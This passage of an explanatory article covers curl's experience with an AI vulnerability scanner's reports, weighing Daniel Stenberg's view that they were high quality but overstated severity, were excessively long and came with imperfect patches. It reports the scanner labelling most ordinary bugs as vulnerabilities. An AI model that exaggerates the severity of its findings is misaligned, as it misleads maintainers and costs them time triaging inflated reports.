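The share of confirmed vulnerabilities would have been 33% (15 of 45) if there were ten, and 56% if there were 20. An outsider comparing curl's result with an older one could therefore mistake a change in curl's rules for a change in the quality of the reports.

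Stenberg makes this kind of comparison but warns that curl's standards for what counts as a vulnerability had changed slightly. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received turned out to describe ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of the scanner's. The change in standards probably explains only part of the difference, because curl would have had to accept 17 of the 36 as vulnerabilities to bring the scanner's share down to about 43%. Stenberg concludes that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

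Anthropic's pilot doesn't contradict this, because a model can be reliable about serious flaws and still exaggerate minor ones. The testers looked only at findings in the top two severity levels, and the curl bundle contained nothing above medium.

curl is also an unusually hard place to find something serious. An earlier scan had already found one severe flaw there, and other researchers were sending reports every day. By November, much of what was left was probably trivial. A project that fewer people had examined might get a more worrying bundle.

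### Long reports, imperfect patches and whether to stay

curl asks people to explain problems briefly, in their own voice, and not to paste in long AI-generated text. The scanner's reports did the opposite. Stenberg found them excessively long however simple the problem was, and wrote that human reporters still do this much better. A maintainer who has to read several pages to learn that one option is misdocumented loses time even though the report is accurate.

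Many of the reports came with a suggested patch. A few patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix. By 18 November, the maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 bugs in less than two weeks while also handling reports from other people, work that might have taken a smaller project months.

The fixes probably made little difference to most users. People usually report a bug because curl did something they didn't expect, whereas the scanner's findings were more theoretical, and some may never cause trouble. Fixing them still improves the code, but it takes time away from problems users have run into.

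Stenberg wrote that curl's maintainers had joined willingly because they want to know about its bugs. But he said the findings were so trivial that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part "if this keeps up".

Leaving might not save curl much work. Stenberg acknowledged that other people with capable models would probably have found and reported the same flaws separately, perhaps several times.

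curl could also ask Anthropic to change how the scanner rates its findings. The service lets maintainers explain how they judge severity, and Stenberg doesn't mention whether curl had done so. If the scanner applied curl's own rules correctly, most of the 36 ordinary bugs would have arrived under that name, alongside the other 23. The maintainers would still have had to fix them, but not to argue about whether they were vulnerabilities.

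If curl does leave, it will go back to receiving only reports that Anthropic's reviewers have checked. Those should contain far fewer trivial findings, because the reviewers start with the most serious ones. But curl may have to wait for a reviewer before it hears about another finding as serious as the one Stenberg praised in October.
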